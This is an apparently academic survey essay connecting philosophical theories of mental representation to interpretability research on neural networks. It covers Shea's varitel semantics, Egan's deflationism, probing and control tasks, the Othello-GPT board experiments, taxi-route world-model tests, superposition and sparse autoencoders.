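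Sprevak argues that detectors can also be representations. Ramsey counts a model as a representation because doing so explains why someone who reasons with it succeeds. But activity in edge-detecting cells also helps to explain why people succeed in dealing with edges. A state could get its content from what causes it, and count as a representation because of its wider role in successful behaviour. This reply seems right about cells that contribute to a larger picture of the scene, but less convincing for a single unit connected directly to an output.

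### Structural correspondence and Newman's objection

If models are the clearest case, a theory has to say what makes something a model. In *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, O'Brien and Opie (2004) answered that a model corresponds structurally to what it represents, and they required the relations among the vehicles to be physical. In a thermometer, a taller column of mercury corresponds to a higher temperature, although mercury columns and temperatures have little else in common. The mapping can be partial, so a crude map still counts as a map. The idea has become popular. Artiga (2026) lists ten versions of the view that using such correspondences is a key feature of representation, and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's 2018 remark about an "emerging consensus" in favour of structural accounts.

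The mathematician Max Newman had raised the main difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had claimed that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure one likes, provided there are enough of them. Suppose a hall, a kitchen, a study and a bedroom stand in a row, and a drawer contains four spoons. Pair each room with a spoon:

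- Hall with spoon 1
- Kitchen with spoon 2
- Study with spoon 3
- Bedroom with spoon 4

We can define a relation R that holds only between spoons 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. R among the spoons then exactly mirrors "next to" among the rooms. We can define such a relation for any of the 24 ways of pairing the spoons with the rooms, and for any four units in any network. If correspondence were enough for representation, the spoons would represent the rooms.

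O'Brien and Opie's restriction to physical relations rules out R, which is just a list of pairs. But four objects have many physical relations to one another, and some of these relations will match the rooms by accident. The usual reply is that only correspondences the system exploits can count. The R-relation between spoons 1 and 2 has no effect on what happens in the drawer. In a network, by contrast, the distance between two patterns can affect what later layers do. Jacqueline Harding later included use by the network among her criteria for representation in language models.

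Morgan finds a detailed version of this reply in the work of the psychologist Randy Gallistel. A rat's internal map represents its surroundings if it meets three conditions:

- The map has some of the same structure as the surroundings.
- The surroundings cause and maintain this match.
- The map guides the rat's behaviour towards those surroundings.

These conditions exclude a group of stars that happens to have the same layout. Ramsey had suggested that the explanation fixes what the map is about, because the scientist is explaining how the rat gets around. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite contents until scientists offered such explanations.

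Morgan argues, however, that Gallistel's conditions don't distinguish models from detectors. A detector with a range of states has a structure that matches a range of conditions, as a model does, and a model controlled by its surroundings also detects them. A plant's internal clock meets Gallistel's conditions too, because its cycle mirrors that of day and night, light keeps it on time, and it guides the plant's behaviour. Morgan doesn't deny that the clock represents the time of day. He concludes that structural representation is not distinctively mental, and that memory and imagination require something more.

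### Shea's theory

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combined functions with exploitable relations in a theory he calls varitel semantics. The theory assumes that representations are supposed to explain why a system succeeds in some circumstances and fails in others. This requires an observer-independent standard of success, which Shea calls a task function.

An outcome is a task function of a system if it is robust and stabilised. It is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. It is stabilised if the fact that it happened in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. There are three ways for this to happen:

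- Natural selection. Ancestors that produced the outcome had more descendants.
- Learning. Feedback made the system more likely to produce the outcome again.
- Persistence. The outcome helped this particular organism to survive.

Shea also accepts deliberate design as a source of task functions in artefacts. Because survival and learning can be sources too, Swampman, the accidental copy of Donald Davidson, is less of a problem for his account. Swampman has no task functions at first, and so no content, but he acquires them once his behaviour has helped to keep him alive or taught him something.

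Internal states can help to achieve such outcomes because of two kinds of relation to the world, correlation and structural correspondence. A state correlates with a condition, and so carries information about it, if it changes the condition's probability, as with NETtalk's units. Shea adds that the change must have the same underlying reason in each case, so that the system can go on relying on it. His main example of structural correspondence is the rat's place cells. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and he argues that rats use this when they plan a route. The rat's processing must respond to the relation among the cells, and the relation among the places must matter to the rat's task.

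This gives Shea an answer to Morgan. A thermometer's column also has ordered states, but a simple thermostat responds to each state separately and ignores their order. A route planner does use the relations among its states. Shea therefore denies that exploiting a correspondence is just a way of exploiting a correlation.

A state's content is the condition whose relation to the state directly explains how the system performs its task function. "Directly" excludes conditions that are relevant only because they correlate with something else. Whether a representation is correct then helps to explain whether the system succeeds or fails. Shea later argued that task functions and exploitable relations should occur together in nature because stabilising processes favour robust outcomes, and computing with states that have exploitable relations to the world is a good way to produce such outcomes.

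### A robot that finds its charger

A made-up robot shows how the theory works. Its task is to reach a charger that is sometimes on its left and sometimes on its right. A lamp usually hangs over the charger, which also hums. The robot's network has four inputs, for light and sound on each side, and one hidden unit, which applies the usual S-shaped curve to this total:

total = 4 × (light on left − light on right) + 4 × (hum on left − hum on right)

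If the unit's activity is above 0.5 the robot turns left, and otherwise it turns right. The network has learned its weights from feedback about whether the battery charged. On three occasions the unit has the same activity for different reasons:

| Situation | Light (left, right) | Hum (left, right) | Unit | Charger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy room | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.88 | Left | Charges |
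| Dark room | 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.88 | Left | Charges |
| Desk lamp on the left | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.88 | Right | Fails |

Reaching the charger is a task function, because the robot does it robustly, by light or by sound, and learning has stabilised it. Suppose that in 200 trials the charger and a radiator are each on the left 100 times, and the unit is above 0.5 in 100 trials. In the trials where the unit is above 0.5, the charger is on the left 90 times and the radiator 60 times. The combined signal is stronger on the left in all 100 of them, since that is what the unit adds up.

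The unit carries information about all three conditions, but they do not explain the robot's success equally well. Turning towards a radiator doesn't charge the battery, and turning towards the stronger signal charges it only when the signal comes from the charger. The charger's position explains the success directly, so the unit's content is that the charger is on the left, even though the unit correlates more strongly with the signal. When the desk lamp misleads the robot, the unit misrepresents where the charger is, which explains why the robot fails.

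The content is still not completely determinate. If chargers are the only sources of electricity around, "there is electricity on the left" explains the success just as well. Shea accepts some indeterminacy of this kind. Since the unit leads directly to a turn, its content is presumably also an instruction to turn left.

Robert Rupert suggested instead that representations should explain behaviour that departs from chance. In its simplest form, this criterion would include too much. The robot also turns towards the radiator in 60% of trials, which is more often than chance, but nothing in its training favoured that result.

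Ramsey could say that the unit is only a complicated firing pin, since the sensors, weights and wheels account for every turn. Shea can answer that this account doesn't explain why the turns tend to end with a charged battery, or what the successes by light and by sound have in common. This pattern of success is real, and the charger's position explains it, but one can state that explanation in terms of correlation and feedback, without the word "content". The case for calling a state a representation is stronger in systems with many interacting states, where it is harder to follow what happens without keeping track of what each state is about.

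Shea intends the theory for states like the robot's and the rat's, not for beliefs or conscious experience. In his 2024 book, he still considered it too early to offer a theory of content for concepts.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan holds that the vehicles are real but their contents are not part of the scientific theory proper. She defended this view in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018), and her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). On her account, a computational theory essentially specifies a mathematical function and the physical states that compute it. In Marr's theory of vision, for example, the mechanism that finds sharp changes in brightness would compute the same function in a world where these changes were unrelated to the edges of objects.

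Egan treats the claim that the mechanism represents edges as a gloss. It connects the mathematics with the ability the theorist wants to explain, here seeing, and theorists choose a gloss to suit their purposes. A biologist studying what frogs eat might describe a frog's state as representing food, while another studying the frog's eye might describe the same state as representing a small, dark, moving thing. On Egan's view they need not disagree, because there is no further fact about which content the state really has.

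The robot's network computes a function: it takes a weighted total and applies a curve to it. An engineer could connect the same network to heat and smell sensors in a machine that looks for kitchens, and it would compute the same function. "The charger is on the left" would no longer be a useful gloss. Shea would agree that the content had changed, but would say this was because the machine had a different task and relied on different correlations.

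Egan can accept these correlations too, but she disagrees with Shea about whether they give the unit a content independently of anyone's interests. Shea thinks they do, which is an attractive view of the robot because the feedback depended on the charger, not on how anyone described it. Egan's view also has a difficulty, since the mathematical description seems to need some interpretation as well. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage means 1, but "or" if low voltage means 1.

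### The denial that basic minds have content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further. Rupert (2018) reports their argument that naturalistic theories fail because of a "hard problem of content", since the states in question do not affect behaviour by serving as representations. Hutto and Myin accept that tree rings vary with a tree's age but deny that this makes the rings true or false. They argue that adding a biological function does not help. Selection can direct an animal's responses at something, as it directs a frog's snap at flies, but a response that goes wrong is not therefore a false claim. Hutto had earlier used functions to give simple states correctness conditions, but with Myin he denies that these states have content at all. In their view, content appears only in creatures that have learned to take part in shared practices that use public symbols, above all language.

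The objection has some force, since a key that fails to open a door is not false either. But the explanation of the robot's failure involves more than an unsuccessful action. The unit had the same activity as on its successful trials, and the turn failed because the charger was in a different place. Those who think this is enough for a simple form of error will not be persuaded by Hutto and Myin. If content requires the kind of truth that sentences have, though, the robot has no content.

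### Small cakes

Guest and Martin (2025) make a related complaint about scientific practice in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?* Their title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake cannot list a small cake as an ingredient. They argue that neuroscientists often break this rule when they explain navigation by saying that the brain contains a "cognitive map". Somebody has to read the map and work out a route from it, which is the ability the scientists set out to explain.

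Guest and Martin also complain that such representations are inert. Researchers typically find a statistical relation between brain activity and something they varied in an experiment, such as an animal's position, and then say that the activity represents it. Saying so doesn't specify what function the brain computes, or how. Guest and Martin regard place cells as observations to be explained, not as the mechanism that explains navigation. They cite Egan for the view that content is an illustrative gloss, and recommend that researchers focus on the vehicles and the operations performed on them. They extend the warning to artificial intelligence, where people's labels and feedback can put human cognition into a model that then appears to work by itself.

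The complaint applies to anyone who only finds a correlation. It is weaker against Shea, whose account of the rat involves no reader of the place cells. The cells activate one another, and this process helps to select a route. But he has to show that the process works this way, which takes more than finding cells that are active in particular places.

The table shows what each view would need to find in a network, and how it would probably apply to the robot.

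| View | What it would need to find | The charger robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | A model that the network uses in place of the thing modelled | A relay, not a representation |
| O'Brien and Opie | Physical relations among states that mirror relations among things | Little structure, since more activity only mirrors a stronger signal from the left |
| Shea | A task function, and a correlation or correspondence that directly explains success at it | A representation that the charger is on the left |
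| Egan | A mathematical function, the states that compute it, and an ability it helps to explain | A weighted total, with "charger on the left" as a gloss |
| Hutto and Myin | Participation in shared practices with public symbols | No content |
| Guest and Martin | A function and a mechanism that explain the behaviour without a human interpreter | The arithmetic explains the turns, and the label "charger detector" adds nothing |

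A researcher could work out the robot's arithmetic from its weights alone. To apply Shea's theory, the researcher would also need to know how the network was trained and where the chargers were. This information is easy to get for the robot, but philosophers disagree about whether training on text gives a language model any comparable functions.

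## Tests for representation in trained networks, 2018 to now

The charger robot's network has only a handful of weights, so anyone can work out what it does from them. A language model has billions, so researchers usually begin by asking what information its activation vectors contain. Their standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from those vectors.

### Probes and control tasks

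Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. She runs several thousand sentences through the model, records each one's activation vector at one layer, and labels the vector "singular" or "plural". She then trains a probe to predict the labels from the vectors, keeping the model's weights fixed, and tests it on new sentences. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each label, while a non-linear probe also has its own hidden units.

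*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probing fits well with informational theories of content. A successful probe shows that the vectors carry information about the property, although a probe that is right 95% of the time falls short of the certainty Dretske required.

A network may not use the information its units carry. A unit's activation could vary with whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural even if all the unit's outgoing weights were 0. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, makes the same point about brains. Information in one brain area may be in a convenient format, but it does not affect behaviour unless it reaches other areas.

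A probe may also learn to compute a property that the network does not represent. For example, a large enough probe could learn some grammar and use it to identify a sentence's subject from vectors that merely record the words. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be 3 and "run" always 7. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

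The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the control task has a selectivity of 4 points. Another that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points and gives better evidence about the network, although it is slightly less accurate.

### Harding's three criteria

Control tasks help with the second problem but not with the first. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, dealt with both by turning conditions that many philosophers accept into experiments. On her account, a pattern of activation vectors represents a property if it meets three criteria:

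- Information. The pattern carries information about the property.
- Use. The network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation. A vector can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. To test for use, the researcher changes a vector so that probes can no longer detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, keeps the vector's other information intact, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. To test for misrepresentation, she takes an input that the network gets wrong, changes the vector so that probes classify the subject correctly, and checks whether the output improves.

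A hypothetical network shows how the tests are related. It continues a sentence with "is" or "are", and one of its layers has three units. Unit 1's activation is normally positive for singular subjects and negative for plural ones. Unit 2 tracks tense. Unit 3 has the same activation as unit 1, but its outgoing weights are all 0. The network calculates the probability of "is" by applying the logistic function to 5 times unit 1's activation.

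| Sentence | Intervention | Unit 1 | Unit 3 | "is" | "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man with the children | None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 99% | 1% |
| The man with the children | Set unit 3 to 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 99% | 1% |
| The man with the children | Set unit 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| The key to the cabinets | None | −0.3 | −0.3 | 18% | 82% |
| The key to the cabinets | Set unit 1 to 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 99% | 1% |

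A probe works equally well on unit 1 and unit 3, so both carry the information. Setting unit 3 to 0 makes no difference, so unit 3 fails the test for use. Setting unit 1 to 0 leaves the network favoring neither "is" nor "are", as one would expect if it had lost the information about the subject's number. If it had switched to "was", the intervention would have disturbed the tense, and the result would not count. In the second sentence, unit 1 is negative although the key is singular, perhaps because "cabinets" is closer to the verb. Correcting its value also corrects the verb, so unit 1 had misrepresented the subject as plural.

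In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to adjust a language model's internal states while it processed a sentence, and its choice of singular or plural verbs improved.

Real networks rarely encode each property in its own unit, and researchers don't know how the later layers read the information. Harding therefore requires the intervention to work for every plausible probe and to preserve information about every other property. No experiment can check every probe and property, so she treats the requirements as ideals that experiments can approach to different degrees.

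*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and is not needed to diagnose a representation. The third test did add little for unit 1, because errors are bound to occur when the network treats negative values as plural and the unit is sometimes negative for singular subjects.

Something must still set the standard of error. In an example from *Use and usability*, a brain area responds both to faces and to objects that look like faces. If one asks only what information the area carries, it makes no mistakes. Its response to the objects is a mistake only if one assumes, for instance, that its task is to find faces. Harding sets her standard by stipulating the task, and deliberately leaves open how a network's states could be about anything beyond the text.

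### Recovering an Othello board

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on colours that may have changed several times.

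Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of earlier ones. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the middle four. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 was next to B4, that discs had colours, or that there was a board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

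The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy chose an illegal move in 0.02% of the test positions.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

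| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network was a check on what the probe could do by itself. Its vectors preserve some information about the moves, but the non-linear probe recovered the board from them only slightly better than the linear one did. Most of the improvement to 1.7% must therefore come from what the model had learned.

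To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square in each of 1,000 positions and adjusted the activation vector until the probe classified that square differently. Later layers partly undid a change to a single layer, so the researchers repeated the adjustment in five layers. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustments.

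In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not have arisen in any legal game. The model averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. It cannot have learned the right moves for them from examples, so the result is strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from something like a board.

These results satisfy Harding's first two criteria fairly well. The near-perfect predictions also suggest that the interventions did not affect the other squares. Her third criterion is harder to apply to a model that makes so few mistakes, because it involves correcting one of the model's own mistakes, whereas Li and colleagues made correct states incorrect.

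### Mine and yours

The poor results of the linear probes had suggested that the model encoded the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code by changing the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. In the model trained on random games, the lowest error rates were as follows:

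| Probe | Labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

A disc is black if it is mine or it is white's turn, but not both. A weighted sum cannot calculate this, for the same reason that a network without hidden units cannot compute "p or q but not both". The non-linear probe had hidden units, so it could convert "mine" and "yours" into colours, which means that at least some of the complexity was in the probe.

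The new code also made interventions easier. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the vector at each layer, instead of adjusting the vector in many small steps. When they changed the owner of a disc, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc, it averaged 0.02, compared with 2.73. They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's.

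A disc on D3 can be described as black or as mine, but these descriptions give the model's state different contents. If the "mine" direction meant "black", the model would be wrong about every disc whenever it was white's turn, yet it predicts legal moves on those turns too. Shea's theory also supports "mine", because ownership explains the model's success more directly than colour does. A move is legal if one of the player's own discs is at the far end of the line, whatever its colour.

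Describing discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white does not change which positions the model can tell apart, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. But the choice matters for predicting what an intervention will do. Adding the "mine" direction for D3 amounts to placing a black disc there on black's turn and a white one on white's turn.

Nanda and colleagues took the case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagined a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activity is the square of a distance. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Egan could regard both descriptions as glosses, but the second describes more directly what the next step of the calculation uses.

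The label "mine" still leaves the direction's content partly open. The player's own discs are exactly those that can serve as the far end of a trap, so the direction could equally represent that property. The same problem arises in deciding whether a frog's visual system represents a fly or a small, dark, moving thing.

The board representation also doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game, the model often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the whole board. Changing the board representation late in the game still changed the moves, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggested that the model might use several methods, including simpler shortcuts for a nearly full board.

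*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the Othello experiments to other language models, including T5 and Bart, and tested them on predicting two moves at a time. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) used probes to identify which rule an illegal move breaks. It also recovered the board with a probe based on Smolensky's tensor products, in which the squares are roles and "mine", "theirs" and "empty" are fillers. This probe has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes on every square. But the researchers built the role and filler structure into the probe, so a good score would not by itself show that the model uses roles and fillers.

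### A street map with impossible streets

A model can predict valid next moves without keeping track of anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts invalid moves only when a column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its predictions are valid in more than 99% of positions.

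The researchers therefore looked further ahead than the next move. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of directions such as "east" and "north", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The street plan had 4,580 intersections. The models chose a valid direction nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activation vectors also appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

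The researchers' two measures compare the continuations that a model accepts after two different routes:

- Sequence compression applies when both routes end at the same intersection. The model should then accept exactly the same continuations after each, and the score is the proportion of pairs for which it does.
- Sequence distinction applies when the routes end at different intersections. Some continuations are then possible from one but not from the other. Recall is the proportion of these differences that the model recognises, and precision is the proportion of the differences in its predictions that are real.

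Suppose four of the shortest continuations are possible only after the first route. If the model identifies three of them, its recall is 3/4. If it treats five continuations as possible only after the first route, and three of them are, its precision is 3/5.

The two measures, compression and distinction, match Chrisley and Holland's conditions for systematic coding. Compression corresponds to having equivalent codes on every visit to a place, and distinction to having those codes only at that place. But Chrisley and Holland compared the predictions from internal codes only one move ahead, whereas Vafa and colleagues considered longer continuations and looked only at outputs.

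The taxi models did much worse on these measures than on choosing the next direction. One of them treated the two routes alike in only half the compression pairs. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models also became much worse at finding routes when the researchers introduced detours.

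Othello-GPT passed the same tests when trained on random games but failed them when trained on championship games. Random games include positions that good players avoid, which may have forced the model to track the board more accurately. But there were also far more random games, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

The taxi models may still have represented the streets, since a map can be inaccurate. However, the map in the study was drawn on the assumption that the models' predictions followed some street plan. The predictions may instead have come from many separate rules of thumb that work on ordinary routes, in which case the models had no map.

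### Orbits without gravity

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would apply what it had learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the positions of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that increases with the two masses and decreases with the square of the distance between them.

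The researchers trained the model further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet, which should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's mechanics. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them did not resemble Newton's law. Different parts of the data also produced different formulas, and the researchers concluded that the model relied on rules of thumb for particular tasks.

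They called their general method an inductive bias probe, although it examines how a model generalises, not its activation vectors. In Othello, for example, they gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on a few examples, and looked at the labels it then gave to other games. Repeating this with many random labellings gives two measures:

respecting state = probability of the same label, given the same board

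distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same label, given different boards

A model that always answers 1 scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The measures depend only on which positions count as the same, so describing the discs as mine and yours instead of black and white does not change the scores. Othello models tended to generalise by the set of legal next moves instead of by the board, so they often treated different boards with the same legal moves alike.

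This seems to conflict with the evidence that Othello-GPT uses a board. Harding's account can reconcile the two results, because on her view a state represents a property relative to a task. The model may use the board to find legal moves but not to learn arbitrary labels. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general and so less explanatory. But a more general claim would have been misleading here, because the board affected one task and apparently had much less effect on the other.

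*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces failed to emerge even with training sets as large as 20 billion tokens. To explain this, it emphasises inductive biases, the tendencies to generalise in one way rather than another that come from a network's design and training. If that is right, the failure is specific to a particular way of building and training transformers, and a different design might succeed.

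The negative result also concerns only one particular theory. Kepler's laws predict positions without using forces, so a model could represent the shapes of orbits and still do badly on the test. Showing that it represented neither forces nor the shapes of orbits would require testing for ellipses as well.

### Whether interpretability needs a theory of content

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that philosophers should be involved in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, partly to help choose what to test for. Researchers in the field often speak of "features", by which they sometimes mean a neuron or a direction in activation space and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve. Williams and colleagues point out that the neuron or direction is a vehicle of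 representation, while the property is a content. Finding out which directions matter in Othello-GPT is therefore a different task from finding out what they represent.

They also argue that a theory of content affects which experiments are worth doing. For example, the results from the taxi models can support different conclusions about what the models represent. On a simple informational theory, a successful probe is evidence that the vectors represent the taxi's location. On a theory based on structural correspondence, the relations among the locations matter too, so the incoherent street map counts against the models.

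One objection is that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues agree that some do, but they think philosophers' training and knowledge of past debates help avoid repeating old mistakes. They answer the demand for proof that philosophy is useful by citing several cases in which researchers have already drawn on it. They also mention Harding's criticism of a popular technique for removing information about a property from activation vectors. She argues that it cannot distinguish the content researchers have in mind from other contents that happen to correlate with it.

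The Othello experiments give their argument only partial support. Nanda and colleagues found the better description by trying different labels, without needing a theory of content. Experiments could distinguish "mine" from "black" because the two descriptions predict different effects from the same intervention. But no experiment within the rules of Othello can distinguish "mine" from "able to serve as the far end of a trap", because the same discs always fit both descriptions. Anyone who thinks only one of these is the content needs a theory to determine which, while on Egan's view there is nothing further to find out.

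## Which parts of a network carry content, 2022 to now

The "mine" directions in Othello-GPT are spread across many units, so no single unit has to stand for a player's disc. In the earlier debate, Smolensky attributed content to single units, Chalmers to patterns over many units, and Shea to clusters of patterns. Since 2022, interpretability researchers have mostly looked for content in directions in activation space, partly because single units proved so hard to interpret.

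### One unit, several meanings

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, described a unit in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Another unit in the network detected only cars, but the next layer spread that unit's information over units that mainly detected dogs. The network seemed to be storing more properties than it had units available.

This is possible if the properties correspond to directions. The linear representation hypothesis says that an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum:

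h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction of length 1 that encodes one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current input. The hypothesis makes three claims:

- A feature has the same direction in every context.
- A stronger feature means a larger multiple of its direction.
- Features combine by addition.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers everything a network represents, while the weak form covers only many of the important features. The Othello experiments support the weak form, since adding a multiple of one direction changed the owner of one disc.

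### Five features in two units

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then recover it. When the features were often active together, a network with two units kept only the two most important features. When each of five features was absent about 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. They called this superposition.

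The directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0.31, 0.95)
- C = (−0.81, 0.59)
- D = (−0.81, −0.59)
- E = (0.31, −0.95)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activation vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the products. If only A is active, the reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The readings for the four inactive features are interference. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. This leaves only A, at 0.69, which a larger weight can restore to 1.

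| Active features | A | B | C | D | E | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | A |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | A and B |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | B |

In the last row, the scheme fails because A and C add up to (0.19, 0.59), which B also produces at a strength of 0.62. The network therefore outputs only B, which lies between them. Two or more features coincide in about 2% of cases if each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, but in 81% of cases if each is active half the time, which makes the scheme useless.

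Superposition also explains why the unit responded to both cats and cars. The first unit in the pentagon is positive for A, B and E, which don't need to have anything in common. Large networks have room for many more features, because two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features this way, researchers have to recover the directions without knowing how many there are. Their usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activation vectors. It works as follows:

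1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the vector h at one layer for each token.
2. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of strengths, f = max(0, W₁h + b₁), where W₁ and b₁ are learned weights and biases.
3. It rebuilds the vector from these strengths, as ĥ = W₂f + b₂. Each column of W₂ is a direction of length 1.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.
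5. People, or another language model, look at the texts that most strongly activate each of the autoencoder's units and give the unit a name.

The loss has two parts:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The best-known results are in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million units on a middle layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 units were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this unit at ten times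 its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The unit's direction therefore affected what the model did, which a successful probe alone would not have shown.

### Splitting, absorption and random weights

The directions an autoencoder finds depend on its size. Templeton and colleagues found one unit for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder and eleven more specific ones in their largest. Williams and colleagues argue that such splitting is a problem only if one expects a network to have one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and the channels in cell membranes without asking which is the real mechanism. Similarly, the best way to divide a network might depend on what one wants to explain.

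That defence works less well for absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A unit that seemed to detect words beginning with S did not activate on "short", because the unit for "short" also encoded its first letter. This lowers the autoencoder's loss. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, and both features have a strength of 1. Using two units incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single unit pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours merging features that the model may keep separate, and the label "begins with S" then misdescribes when the unit is active.

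Chance also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, but with different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. A pluralist can accept different decompositions for different purposes, but these two autoencoders had the same purpose.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raises a more basic worry. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders' units scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as units from trained models did. Text has its own structure, and a random network preserves some of it, so a unit that responds only to one word can get a clear name even though the model has learned nothing. A clear name is therefore weak evidence that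 a direction affects the model's output, and researchers also need to test this with interventions.

### Circles and curves

Some features need more than one dimension to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so counting two days on from Monday is a turn of about 103 degrees. Moving a model's activation around the circle changed its answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. This suggests that the model uses the circle to calculate the answer.

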